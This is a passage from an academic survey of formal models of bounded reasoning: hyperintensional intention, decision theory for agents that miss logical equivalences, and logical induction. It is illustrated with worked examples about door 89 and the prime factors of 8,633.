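The treatment example comes closer, since a 50% chance of keeping the teeth is a 50% chance of losing them. But we probably understand the first description as "at least a 50% chance of keeping them" and the second as "at least a 50% chance of losing them", which are not equivalent. A treatment with an 80% chance of success would fit the first but not the second. The patient may also have control over his chance of losing his teeth, since he would certainly lose them if he refused treatment, and accepting it lowers the risk to 50%.

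Khaitovich and Özgün can answer the point about control with a theory they mention in a footnote, on which an agent controls an outcome only if the explanation of the outcome centres on what the agent does. The patient's decision explains why he has a chance of keeping his teeth, while the disease explains why he may still lose them. Two statements can be true in the same worlds even though only one explains the other. "It is true that grass is green" is true because grass is green, not the other way round. On this theory, intention is hyperintensional because control is, and control is hyperintensional because explanation is. Anyone who thinks control is just the power to make something true will not accept this theory of control.

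The corridor is a cleaner case. Suppose an agent has orders to open door 89 and knows, from factoring 8,633 for some other purpose, that 89 is that number's smallest prime factor. It still seems wrong to say that the agent intends to open the door numbered with the smallest prime factor of 8,633, because that description is irrelevant to the problem it is trying to solve. Ignorance doesn't explain this, since the agent knows that both descriptions pick out the same door, and neither does lack of control, since it has as much control under one description as under the other.

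### Decision problems as ways of dividing up the worlds

Beddor and Goldstein had already made relevance part of their theory in 2023. They hold that an intention answers the question of what to do, much as a belief answers a question about how things are. In Khaitovich and Özgün's presentation of the theory, a decision problem divides the possible worlds into non-overlapping cells, one for each complete solution. Someone who has to get to the railway station might divide the worlds into those where she goes by bus, by tram and on foot. A partial solution is a union of cells, such as "by bus or by tram", and she may settle on that if both leave from the same stop.

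In Beddor and Goldstein's first version, an agent intends φ only if the set of worlds where φ is true is a partial solution to its problem, which means it must be a union of the problem's cells. This explains why the dentist's patient does not intend the pain. Her problem divides the worlds into two cells, those where she has the filling and those where she does not. She is in pain in every world in the first cell, but also in some worlds in the second, where she has toothache and no filling, so the pain worlds are not a union of cells. However, the condition depends only on the set of worlds where φ is true, so closure under equivalence holds without exception.

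The second version looks at what a sentence is about. The subject matter of a basic sentence p is the division of the worlds into those where p is true and those where it is false. A negation has the same subject matter as the sentence it negates. The subject matter of "φ and ψ", and likewise of "φ or ψ", is the finer division that results from drawing the lines for φ and the lines for ψ together. Then, if C is the set of worlds in which all of the agent's intentions are satisfied:

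*The agent intends φ if and only if φ is true in every world in C and every cell of φ's subject matter is a union of cells of the agent's decision problem.*

An intention does not extend to every equivalent description. "The tooth is filled" is true in the same possible worlds as "the tooth is filled, and either it hurts or it doesn't". But the longer sentence distinguishes pain from no pain, and that distinction is not part of the patient's problem, so she intends only that the tooth be filled.

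However, the model cannot separate two basic sentences, p and q, that are true in the same worlds. They divide the worlds in the same way, so they have the same subject matter, and an agent that intends p must intend q. Even the model's answer in the dentist case depends on the pain and the filling not occurring in exactly the same worlds. If the tooth never hurts when left alone and nothing else could hurt the patient, she is in pain in exactly the worlds where she has the filling, and the model implies that she intends the pain. It is hard to see why ruling out toothache should change what she intends.

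Khaitovich and Özgün add a problem about parts. A clerk sells tickets at a station where one train leaves from each of two platforms every hour. Train (2;13) leaves from platform 2 at 13:00. A customer who was sent to buy a ticket for train (2;13) knows nothing else about it and asks for it by number. The clerk looks through a pile of 48 tickets for the right one. He knows the timetable by heart, but he is only matching numbers and does not intend that the customer travel at 13:00.

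In the partition model he has to. His problem has a cell for each ticket and one for no ticket. Joining the cells for (1;13) and (2;13) gives "the customer gets a ticket for 13:00", which is therefore a partial solution, and it is true in every world where he succeeds. A division into cells contains every coarser division, whether or not the agent is interested in it. Like the agent with orders to open door 89, the clerk has all the control he needs, because he can pick any ticket in the pile.

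### Decision problems without internal structure

Khaitovich and Özgün's solution is to stop building decision problems out of worlds. In their model a problem is a basic object with no internal structure. Two problems can combine into a larger one, and one problem is part of another if combining them just gives the second. The modeller chooses which problems each basic sentence would help to solve, subject to one condition: a sentence that helps to solve a problem also helps to solve any larger problem that contains it. Suppose the agent is working on problem *a*. Then:

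*The agent intends φ if and only if φ is true in every world in C and φ is a partial solution to a.*

To see how this blocks the fourth principle, let p be "door 89 is opened" and q "the door numbered with the smallest prime factor of 8,633 is opened". Let *a* be the problem of which door to open, *b* a homework question about factors, and *c* the two combined. The modeller stipulates that p helps to solve *a* and *c*, and that q helps to solve *b* and *c*. An agent working on *a* then intends p but not q, although the two are true in exactly the same worlds. The model also blocks the third principle, because the agent does not intend "p, and either q or not q".

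Several principles still hold. Intentions are consistent. Nobody intends both φ and not-φ, because C contains at least one world and the two cannot both be true there. Intentions also agglomerate, so an agent that intends φ and intends ψ intends "φ and ψ", and the converse holds too. An agent also intends any necessary consequence of what it intends if that consequence is a partial solution to its problem. Khaitovich and Özgün prove that everything valid in the model follows from these principles and a few more basic ones. Steven Sverdlik has objected that agglomeration pushes an agent towards one enormous compound intention. Khaitovich and Özgün adopt it but leave a closer analysis for later.

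A sentence is a partial solution to the agent's problem exactly if every basic sentence in it is. This follows from the rules for complex sentences. A negation helps to solve the same problems as the sentence it negates. "φ or ψ" helps to solve a problem if φ and ψ both do. "φ and ψ" helps to solve a problem if the problem splits into two parts, with φ helping to solve one part and ψ the other. The rule for "and" is equivalent to the rule for "or", because a sentence that helps to solve a part also helps to solve the whole, and any problem can be split so that both parts are the whole problem.

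In effect, the agent has a list of basic sentences that bear on its problem, and it intends whatever is true throughout C and built only from sentences on the list. This has the same form as an awareness model in which the agent is aware of some basic sentences and of everything built from them. Khaitovich and Özgün reject awareness as an explanation because the patient is fully aware of the pain. They use relevance to a problem instead, which better explains why she does not intend the pain, but the modeller still has to decide sentence by sentence what is relevant.

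The simpler form also shows that the model does little to represent an agent that is bad at reasoning. The model treats any two equivalent sentences alike if they are built from the same basic sentences, however long it would take to see that they are equivalent. On this model, an agent that intends to follow the clues and rules of a Sudoku already intends every digit of the solution, which is the same problem that Sudoku raised for Hawke and colleagues' topics. The model covers ignorance only where the agent lacks a concept, as with cysteine.

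An agent may fail to see that two descriptions are equivalent, or may see it and still intend only one of them. Informing the agent often shows which is the case. A Sudoku player who is told that the top left corner takes a 7 writes it in. The patient already knows about the pain, and telling her again would not make her aim at it. A model of a bounded agent therefore needs both a limit on what the agent can work out, such as the levels of effort that Klassen and colleagues propose, and a restriction on what it intends.

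### Does the description change what the agent does?

A sceptic could say that all these examples are about how we talk. The clerk hands over the same ticket whether we describe it by its number or by its platform and time, and the agent in the corridor opens the same door. Perhaps each case involves only one intention, and some ways of reporting it merely sound odd.

This treats an intention as a description of a finished action. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, starts from the observation that we use the notion of intention both for actions and for states of mind. A person may start a car intentionally, and a person may intend to start it, which does not guarantee that the car starts. Intending is a state that can guide an agent long before it acts, or when it never acts at all. Bratman gives this state three roles in planning:

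- **It sets problems.** The patient who intends a filling has to find a dentist and a free afternoon. She does not look for ways of being in pain.
- **It rules out other plans.** She cannot accept an invitation for the same hour, but she can accept an anaesthetic. If she intended the pain, she would have to refuse it.
- **It makes the agent check for success.** If the dentist stops before the tooth is filled, she books another appointment. If the filling turns out to be painless, she does not go back to get the pain she missed.

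Because of these roles, the difference between the filling and the pain is not just verbal. A difference between equivalent descriptions is harder to find, because no plan can achieve one without the other, but it appears when the plan fails. Suppose that the ticket for train (2;13) is missing from the pile. One clerk intended the customer to get a ticket for train (2;13), and another intended her to get a ticket for platform 2 and 13:00. Both know that the two descriptions are equivalent and that they can no longer achieve what they intended.

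An agent that intends "φ and ψ" also intends φ and intends ψ. So the second clerk intended that the customer should get a ticket for 13:00, and she still can, since there is also a 13:00 train from platform 1. What the clerk does next depends on how committed he is. Rao and Georgeff distinguish three kinds of agent. Blindly committed agents keep an intention until they believe they have achieved it, single-minded agents keep it only while they believe it is still an option, and open-minded agents keep it only while it is still one of their goals. If the second clerk is single-minded, he gives up on the missing ticket, keeps the intention about 13:00, and hands over the ticket for train (1;13). The first clerk never had an intention about 13:00, so he searches the drawers or tells the customer that the ticket is gone, which is more useful to her if she was sent to buy only that ticket.

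This answers the sceptic, but a defender of possible worlds has a better reply. The two clerks may rank the failures differently. One prefers worlds where the customer at least leaves at 13:00, and the other does not care. If we include those preferences, the clerks have different utility functions, and we can explain what they do without mentioning a description. On this view, the mistake was to represent a goal by the set of worlds that fully satisfy it rather than by a ranking of all the worlds.

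The same reply can be made about the corridor. If door 89 is jammed, an agent ordered to open the door numbered with the smallest prime factor of 8,633 might well try door 97, the other prime factor. An agent ordered to open door 89 would have no reason to. Yet the utility functions u₁ and u₂ from the start of the report are the same function, which equals 0 in every world where door 89 stays shut, so under it neither agent has a reason to prefer door 97 to any other. Either the agents had further preferences from the beginning, in which case their goals were never equivalent, or the wording of their orders led them to different substitutes.

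The first answer is enough for an agent with a complete ranking of worlds, but bounded agents seldom have one. Whoever gives the order has usually not thought about jammed doors, and the agent has not stored a preference for every way its plan could go wrong. It has to work out a next-best option when it needs one, and the description under which it holds its goal may be most of the information it has for doing so.

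## Choosing between options whose equivalence goes unseen

The way an option is described can affect an agent's choice even when nothing goes wrong with its plan, because the agent may not see what it would get from the option. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, imagines offering a person either $100 or a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1, and otherwise contains $200. Even if the digit is not 1, a cautious person who has not computed it might take the $100.

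Savage's 1954 version of standard decision theory cannot describe this person. It represents each option as an act, a function that assigns an outcome to every state of the world. States are possible worlds, and the digit is the same in all of them, so the box is the act that yields $200 in every state. Nobody who prefers more money to less would choose $100 over that.

Lipman gives three reasons not to add impossible states directly to Savage's theory, as Hintikka did for knowledge. First, an agent that can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits would need at least 100,000 states, and the theory would require it to rank every way of assigning money to them, a strange demand of a limited agent. Second, the modeller would have to justify including some absurd states and not others. Third, Savage's agents must have sensible preferences on learning that the true state lies in any given set, but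 it is unclear what anyone should prefer on learning that envelope *a* holds $10 more than *b*, *b* $10 more than *c*, and *c* $10 more than *a*.

### Deriving the states from the agent's choices

Lipman's solution is to begin with the possible states only, and to derive the impossible ones from the agent's preferences, just as Savage derived probabilities and utilities. His theory has three ingredients:

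- **Information.** The agent may receive any consistent set of sentences. A possible state is a consistent set to which no further sentence can be added without contradiction.
- **Acts.** An act assigns an amount of money to each possible state.
- **Rankings.** For each set of information *I*, the agent has a ranking of the acts. This is the ranking it acts on after hearing *I* and doing whatever thinking it does.

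An agent that maximises expected utility in the standard way uses information to rule out states, so it must rank the acts the same way after hearing either of two logically equivalent sets of statements.

Let p again be "door 89 is the target" and q "the door numbered with the smallest prime factor of 8,633 is the target". There are two possible states, one where p and q are both true and one where both are false. A ticket pays $10 if door 89 is the target. An agent that hears p values the ticket at $10. If it hears q instead and has no time to factor 8,633, it values the ticket at $7. But each report is true only in the state where the ticket pays $10, so no probabilities over the two states can produce both values.

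Now add an impossible state in which q is true and p is false. Hearing p rules this state out, but hearing q does not. Assume that the agent simply maximises expected money, that the ticket pays nothing in the impossible state, and that the agent gives this state a probability of 0.3 after hearing q. The ticket is then worth

0.7 × $10 + 0.3 × $0 = $7.

To decide which states to add in general, Lipman looks at what information changes the agent's ranking. *I* is at least as informative to the agent as *I*′ if the agent treats the two as equivalent, or if adding *I*′ to *I* rules out no possible state and leaves the ranking unchanged. In the example, adding q to p makes no difference, while adding p to q raises the value of the ticket from $7 to $10. So p is more informative to this agent than q. The extended set of states must be chosen so that *I* is at least as informative as *I*′ exactly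 when every state that fits *I* also fits *I*′.

Lipman proves that such a set of states exists if and only if the agent's preferences meet two conditions:

1. If *I* is at least as informative as *I*′, and *I*′ as *I*″, then *I* is at least as informative as *I*″.
2. *I* is at least as informative as *I*′ exactly when it is at least as informative as each sentence in *I*′ taken singly.

His main theorem also assumes that each ranking can be represented by numbers, with better acts getting higher ones. It requires finitely many possible states, finitely many different rankings, and a technical condition that holds, for example, whenever the language contains a contradiction. Under these assumptions, the agent chooses as if maximising expected utility over the extended set of states. The possible states cannot all have probability zero because, as Lipman notes, the result would otherwise be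 almost trivial.

These assumptions exclude very little. An agent that sees every logical equivalence satisfies the two conditions, and so does one that sees none. The probabilities also depend on what acts pay in impossible states, which the theorem does not restrict. The figure of 0.3 assumed that the ticket paid nothing in the impossible state. If it paid $4 there, the probability would have to be 0.5. One version of Lipman's proof gives every state the same probability and adjusts the payoffs to produce the required values.

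An extra state in the representation also doesn't show that the agent has missed a piece of logic. Savage's sure-thing principle requires that a preference between two acts not depend on states in which they have the same outcome. Lipman shows that an agent that recognises every logical equivalence but violates this principle can also be represented as an expected-utility maximiser if the modeller adds enough states. Conversely, according to *Hypothetical Expected Utility* (2021), the economists Esponda and Vespa showed that many experimental results attributed to poor reasoning about contingencies can be recast as violations of the sure-thing principle.

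However, the theorem does exclude an important case, in which hints help an agent only when combined. People use hints like this all the time. Suppose an agent that has heard q may also receive two hints, that 8,633 = 93² − 4² and that a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b). Either hint alone may not help it, but with both it gets 89 × 97 and goes to door 89. This violates condition 2, because for this agent q is at least as informative as each hint but not as the two together. If each hint is true in every state that fits q, then so are both, and hearing them cannot rule out any of those states.

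Condition 1 excludes some agents that have a fixed amount of time to reason. Lipman describes an agent that can get from *I* to *I*′ but no further, though it could have reached *I*″ if it had started from *I*′. By his definition, this agent violates the condition only if being told *I*′ in addition to *I* doesn't help it get further, but this is surely true of some agents with little time. Lipman accepts that his theory leaves out reasoning with limited resources, the kind of bounded rationality that most naturally comes to mind.

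The theory would also be hard to test. An experimenter needs to know how the same agent would rank the acts after hearing only p and after hearing only q, but an agent that has already heard p cannot be tested on q alone.

Another limitation is that the agent receives information in words, but the acts it ranks have no wording. If p and q are logically equivalent, a ticket that pays $10 if p and a ticket that pays $10 if q pay the same in every possible state. They are therefore the same act, and the agent cannot prefer one to the other. Lipman suggests letting acts depend on sentences instead of states, with contracts as an application. If a contract guarantees the same payment in every possible state, but one party cannot see that it does, that party may find it risky and insist on a simpler one.

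### Bets on sentences

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2026), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, start with options that do have a wording. A bet consists of a sum of money and a list of sentences, and it pays the sum if at least one sentence on the list is true. They then define what an agent takes to follow from what:

*The agent perceives that φ implies ψ if and only if adding φ to any list that contains ψ never changes what the bet is worth to it.*

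If φ can be true only when ψ is, someone who already wins if ψ is true gains nothing from also winning if φ is true.

An agent has read on a sign that door 89 is the target. It values a $10 bet on p at $10 but a $10 bet on q at only $7, although both pay $10 in every possible state that the sign leaves open. Adding p to the list that contains only q raises the bet's value to $10, which shows that the agent does not see that p implies q. If the agent maximises expected money, the probability of 0.3 is no longer arbitrary. A bet on q by definition pays nothing wherever q is false, so an agent that values it at $7 must give a probability of 0.3 to impossible states where p is true and q is false.

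Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's own result does not need probabilities. If the agent's preferences over bets are transitive and reflexive (each bet is at least as good as itself), then there is a set of states such that the agent perceives that φ implies ψ exactly when ψ is true in every state where φ is true. More than one set of states can fit the agent's choices, but there is always a largest one, and there is also a smallest one if the agent distinguishes only finitely many lists.

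This makes it possible to distinguish between explanations of the same error. In a 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice. 85% of subjects thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Perhaps they took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, or took "and" to mean "or", as in "he invited friends and colleagues". An experimenter could test this by offering a bet that pays if "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" is true, then offering to make it also pay if "Linda is a bank teller" is true. A subject who reads "and" as "or" would gain nothing from the change, while one who reads "bank teller" narrowly would pay extra for it.

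The framework also distinguishes learning an ordinary fact, which rules out states, from realising that a feminist bank teller is still a bank teller, which need not rule out any. Someone who realises this still thinks that Linda may be a teller only, a feminist only, or both, but now counts "Linda is a bank teller" as true in the last case as well as the first.

Failures of this kind can persist. In an experiment that Piermont and Zuazo-Garin adapt from Esponda and Vespa, a subject and two computers vote on whether a hidden state is red or blue, and the subject wins $20 if the majority is right. If the state is red, both computers vote red. If it is blue, each votes blue with probability two-thirds. The subject also sees a signal that is right two-thirds of the time, but should ignore it and always vote blue. Their vote matters only if the computers disagree, which can happen only if the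 state is blue. After 40 rounds, 80% of subjects still did not vote this way. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin model them as treating "my vote decides the outcome" as unrelated to the state. Bets could test this explanation, because subjects who saw the connection would pay nothing extra for a bet on blue that also paid out if their vote decided the outcome.

### Options written as programs

Agents act on sentences as well as bet on them. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009) treat the options as small programs. These consist of simple actions, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM", and tests, which are yes-or-no questions about the world. If *t* is a test and *a* and *b* are programs, then "if *t* then *a* else *b*" is also a program.

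The theory does not assume any states at the outset. With n basic tests there are 2ⁿ ways of answering all of them, and the agent also has a *theory*, which is a set of statements it takes for granted. The combinations of answers that fit this theory play the role of states. Here are two programs for an agent walking down the corridor:

- **Program A:** if this door's number is 89, then open it, else walk on.
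- **Program B:** if this door's number is the smallest prime factor of 8,633, then open it, else walk on.

Two tests have four possible combinations of answers. The programs do the same thing if the answers are both yes or both no, and different things otherwise. If the agent's theory includes the statement that the two tests always have the same answer, only the two matching combinations remain, and the programs are equivalent according to that theory.

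The main axiom, cancellation, compares two equally long lists of programs. Suppose the two lists perform the same simple actions the same number of times in every combination of answers the agent's theory allows. If the agent finds each program on the first list, except the last, at least as good as its counterpart on the second, then it must find the last program on the second list at least as good as the last on the first. Otherwise it would prefer one list to the other item by item, although both contain the same actions. When each list has only one program, cancellation implies that the agent must be indifferent between programs that are equivalent under its own theory. With longer lists, it also implies that a preference between *a* and *b* if *t* is true cannot depend on what happens if *t* is false.

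Blume and colleagues prove that if an agent's preferences among programs satisfy suitable axioms, we can derive from them a set of states, a set of outcomes, probabilities and utilities such that the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. The theorem doesn't require the agent to be able to compare every pair of programs, partly because some comparisons would take too much computation. When the agent can't compare some pairs, the theorem yields a range of probabilities or utilities.

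Their main illustration is a 1982 experiment on lung cancer treatment. One group of subjects learned that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the post-operative period, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. For radiation therapy the figures were 100, 77 and 22. Another group saw the same data expressed as deaths, with 10, 32 and 66 for surgery and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. In the first group 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% in the second. In a theory based on programs, "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" are separate tests, and an agent that does not recognize that they are equivalent can prefer surgery under one description and radiation under the other without being inconsistent.

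This account works well for an agent that lacks a connecting fact, but less well for one that has the facts and cannot put them together. Sudoku is a problem here, as it was for topics and intentions. Cancellation requires an agent that takes the rules and clues for granted to be indifferent between programs that differ only in tests that the rules and clues make equivalent. This indifference amounts to having solved the puzzle. Blume and colleagues therefore extend the theory to states where a test and its negation are both true, or neither is. This brings back impossible worlds and the question of which ones to include.

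Later work uses options that are closer to goals. In *Language-based Decisions* (2021), an option has the form "if ψ, then bring it about that φ". A description like "open a prime-numbered door" doesn't specify which door the agent will open. In *Sequential Language-based Decisions* (2023), Bjorndahl and Halpern extend this approach to plans with several steps and derive from the agent's preferences a function that represents how the agent fills in the details a description leaves out.

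### Deciding what to think about

An agent that is unsure whether two options are equivalent can often find out by thinking, so it also has to decide whether thinking is worthwhile. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, begin with a case that standard theory gets wrong. Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Dr Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. It is seconds before noon, and Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note nearby. Watson should obviously look. But on standard theory, the solution has probability 1 from the start because it is a logical truth, so looking would take a little effort and gain him nothing.

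If we give probabilities to sentences without requiring those probabilities to be coherent, Watson can think "it is sunny and windy" more likely than "it is sunny". Requiring him to respect only the obvious entailments fails, as "whatever follows easily" did for knowledge, because a chain of obvious steps can lead to a conclusion that is hard to see.

Incoherent probabilities also leave it unclear what an option is worth. Suppose a pianist must press a key with one finger of her left hand. "Use the second finger from the left" and "use the fourth finger from the right" describe the same option, but incoherent probabilities may give the two descriptions different expected utilities. A theorist would need some principled way of choosing between the descriptions.

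Elga and Rayo keep the coherence requirement but give each agent more than one set of probabilities. For example, two people may both know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it, but when asked for a six-letter English word ending in "mt", one writes it down and the other is stuck. The second person could easily use the word in an essay, so the two differ in the conditions under which they can access the information. Elga and Rayo therefore represent an agent's state of mind as a table that assigns a coherent probability function to each condition in which the agent might have to choose. The agent should maximise expected utility using the function for the condition it is in.

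All these functions are defined over possible worlds, so none can give any probability to 8,633 having a different smallest prime factor. A function can, however, divide its probability between hypotheses about which door the words "the smallest prime factor of 8,633" pick out. This is Stalnaker's proposal that mathematical ignorance is ignorance about words, and the objection to it was that an agent may know what all the words mean. Elga and Rayo can answer that each relevant fact is available to the agent in some condition, but the agent is never in a condition where all of them are available together.

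Elga and Rayo add a requirement of local coherence to exclude agents with no grasp of logic. In each condition the agent is attending to certain sentences, and its probabilities must respect the usual meanings of "and", "or" and "not" as applied to those sentences. For example, if it is attending to A and to B, then "A and B" cannot be more probable than A. The agent may still miss entailments between sentences it is not attending to. Even this requirement can be too strong. Someone about to receive a card from a shuffled pack may correctly give an ace 4/52, a heart 13/52 and the ace of hearts 1/52. Local coherence then requires exactly 16/52 for "an ace or a heart", but Elga and Rayo agree with the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci that we would often excuse a different answer.

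On this theory, an agent thinks by moving from one condition to another. When it attends to new sentences, the obvious facts about them become available, and it updates every function in its table on those facts. The agent should choose what to attend to next by expected utility, as with any other choice.

The formal model covers only "and", "or" and "not", but the same idea applies in the corridor if we treat single steps of arithmetic as obvious once the agent attends to them. A prize of $10 is behind the door numbered with the smallest prime factor of 8,633, and the agent may open one door. It knows that 8,633 is not prime, and it has tried every prime up to 79 without success. The smallest prime factor of a composite number is never larger than its square root, here about 92.9, so only 83 and 89 are left. The agent gives each a probability of 0.5. Dividing by 83 would take effort worth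 $1 to it. Its options are:

- **Open door 83 or door 89 now.** Expected value: 0.5 × $10 = $5.
- **Divide by 83, then open the right door.** Expected value: $10 − $1 = $9.

So it should divide. It attends to the product 83 × 104, finds that it is 8,632, and concludes that 83 does not divide 8,633. Updating on this lowers its probability for door 83 to zero, so it opens door 89. If the division had cost $6, the expected value of thinking would have been $4, and the agent should have guessed. For a number with 617 digits, it could not afford any line of thought likely to lead to the answer.

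Working out that thinking is worth $9 also takes thought, and so does deciding whether to work that out, which threatens a regress. Elga and Rayo reply that the table is a theorist's description of the agent, and that the agent need not multiply anything. Lipman says the same about his impossible states. But Elga and Rayo concede that at some point an agent must pick an option without weighing the time and effort that deciding takes, and they leave this for further work.

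Elga and Rayo's theory also shares a weakness with the models of knowledge that could fit any agent. If the conditions are specific enough, a table can reproduce whatever the agent does without explaining it. Elga and Rayo ask for conditions fine enough to capture the agent's rational dispositions and coarse enough to describe them systematically, but they have no formula for striking this balance.

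### When different treatment is a mistake

Suppose three agents all value a ticket at $10 if its wording mentions door 89, and at $7 if the wording mentions the smallest prime factor of 8,633. (For Lipman, the wording must be part of the information the agent receives.) The hurried agent has one second to answer and has never factored the number. The informed agent has just worked out that 8,633 is 89 × 97 and is looking at both descriptions. The idle agent has all afternoon and expects that checking would take little effort and gain it money, but does not check.

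| Theory | Hurried agent | Informed agent | Idle agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipman | No mistake | No mistake | No mistake |
| Piermont and Zuazo-Garin | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |
| Blume and colleagues | No mistake | Mistake | No mistake |
| Elga and Rayo | No mistake | Mistake | Mistake |

Lipman's conditions do not require an agent to recognise any particular equivalence, so all three agents can satisfy them. He intends his theory for agents that fail to see an equivalence, not for agents that see it and ignore it. But he infers what an agent recognises from its choices alone, so his method would assign the informed agent an impossible state that the agent does not take seriously.

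Piermont and Zuazo-Garin compare the implications an agent perceives with those that hold according to the modeller. All three agents fail by that standard, and would fail equally if the number had 617 digits. The standard is useful for classifying errors but not for assigning blame.

The test for Blume and colleagues is whether the equivalence follows from what the agent takes for granted. The informed agent has accepted the equivalence, so cancellation requires that agent to be indifferent between the options. One could always defend an informed agent that is not indifferent by claiming that the equivalence is not part of its theory, so a modeller needs evidence besides the agent's choices, such as what it says when asked.

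Only Elga and Rayo's theory distinguishes the hurried agent from the idle one. This seems right, since only the idle agent could have done better. However, they judge the decision not to think by the agent's own probabilities at the time. If the idle agent had wrongly expected checking to be useless, it would have made no mistake by this standard. Criticising that expectation would require a theory of how a bounded agent should learn from experience how useful its thinking is.

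The verdict on the informed agent depends on extensionality, which neither Blume and colleagues nor Elga and Rayo argue for separately. It follows from cancellation in Blume and colleagues' theory, and from defining probabilities over possible worlds in Elga and Rayo's. Someone who thinks an agent may knowingly prefer one description of a ticket to another would reject those assumptions and want to know what the agent stands to lose.

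## Probabilities for statements not yet proved or refuted

An agent that has not factored 8,633 might assign a probability of 0.7 to the claim that its smallest prime factor is 89. The theories of choice above describe what such an agent would do, but they give no reason to prefer 0.7 to 0.2 and do not determine how the probability should change while the agent thinks.

Ordinary probability theory cannot represent uncertainty about theorems that have not yet been proved, because it gives every theorem probability 1 and equivalent statements equal probabilities from the start. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* (2016) that if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, an agent that obeys the theory must be as sure of this as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

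Bayes' theorem does not help either, because it is a rule for learning from observation. Suppose a computer runs a known program on some input. Someone may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see, in which case they have to look at the coin. Or they may know the input but not have had time to work out what the program does with it, in which case they only need to think. This second kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty, and it concerns statements that logic or mathematics already settles but the agent has not yet worked out. An agent that assigns probability 1 to every theorem cannot have logical uncertainty.

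### Early repairs

The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that an agent's probabilities should respect an entailment only once the agent knows about it. An agent that is sure door 89 is the target may give probability 0.7 to the equivalent statement about prime factors, but must raise that probability to 1 when it factors the number. Hacking also wanted a weaker form of the Dutch book argument. The usual form is too demanding, as Ellery Eells later noted, because a bookmaker can run a Dutch book against anyone who doesn't know even one logical fact that the bookmaker knows.

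Daniel Garber came to the subject in 1983 from a puzzle about evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory when Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for it. They took this as strong support for Einstein's theory. But in standard probability theory, a fact that already has probability 1 cannot raise the probability of anything. Garber answered that scientists had learned a different fact, that general relativity implied the orbit. He treated "A implies B" as a basic sentence with its own probability, and required only that B be certain given A and "A implies B". Learning that an implication holds can then change other probabilities. His agent still recognises every truth of propositional logic.

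In work published in 2004, Haim Gaifman made probabilities relative to an agent's resources. The agent considers a limited set of sentences and has a limited capacity for deduction, and its probabilities need to be coherent only within those limits. Two equivalent sentences must have the same probability if the agent has enough resources to deduce that they are equivalent.

All three proposals relax the constraints on an agent that has not found a proof. They give much less guidance on which probabilities it should assign in the meantime, though mathematicians have opinions about this. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to become more confident that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, although the bound does not prove it. Most people would assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a given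 digit far into the decimal expansion of π is a 7.

A simple program could eventually be right about every theorem. It would give every sentence probability 0, search through all possible proofs, and change a sentence's probability to 1 when it found a proof of it. But its probabilities would be no use to anyone who needed an estimate before then.

### A market in sentences

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.7. The prices change daily while a separate program, the deductive process, slowly publishes theorems. By day n it has published a finite list Dₙ, from which nothing is ever withdrawn. For example, Dₙ could contain every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers).

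On day n, a *plausible world* is an assignment of true or false to all sentences that respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence in Dₙ true. Many plausible worlds are impossible. For example, there may be one where the smallest prime factor of 8,633 is 83, until the process outputs theorems that rule it out. These are impossible worlds of the kind Hintikka introduced, with a rule for which ones to include. Halpern and Pucella imagined an agent that discards the worlds that fail some quick test, and here the test becomes stricter every day.

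A trader is a program that places an order each day. It has to produce the day-n order in time polynomial in n, so it can think for longer as the days go by. The order is a formula that specifies how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices, and the quantities must vary continuously with the prices. A trader can sell shares it does not own, in which case it owes $1 for each one that turns out to be true. Its net worth is its cash plus the value of its shares, and this may differ from one plausible world to another. Then:

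*A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, never falls below some fixed limit but rises above every limit.*

*A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.*

In the informal version in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), no such trader with finite risk tolerance can earn unbounded profits. This relaxes the ban on Dutch books in two ways. It applies only to efficient bookmakers, and it allows the agent a small sure loss but not losses that grow without bound.

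Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem appears in Dₙ, the trader risks only the finite amount it has spent. From then on it makes 50 cents a day for certain, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved. Suppose "φ or ψ" is a theorem, but neither φ nor ψ is provable. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each cost $5 in total. Once the process outputs "φ or ψ", the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

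### Two days of trading

Suppose a slow program determines which doors in the corridor are locked. Let φ be "the program locks door 89", and ψ be "the program locks the door numbered with the smallest prime factor of 8,633". Both are mathematical statements because they concern the output of a computation. They are equivalent because the smallest prime factor of 8,633 is 89.

Each day, a trader compares the prices of the two sentences, buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. It trades ten shares of each for every dollar of difference. Garrabrant and colleagues use the same kind of trade, without the factor of ten, for a sentence and its double negation.

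On day 1, φ costs 70 cents and ψ costs 40 cents. The difference is 30 cents, so the trader sells three shares of φ for $2.10 and buys three of ψ for $1.20, which leaves it with 90 cents in cash. The process has not yet published anything that connects the two sentences, so there are plausible worlds where only one of them is true.

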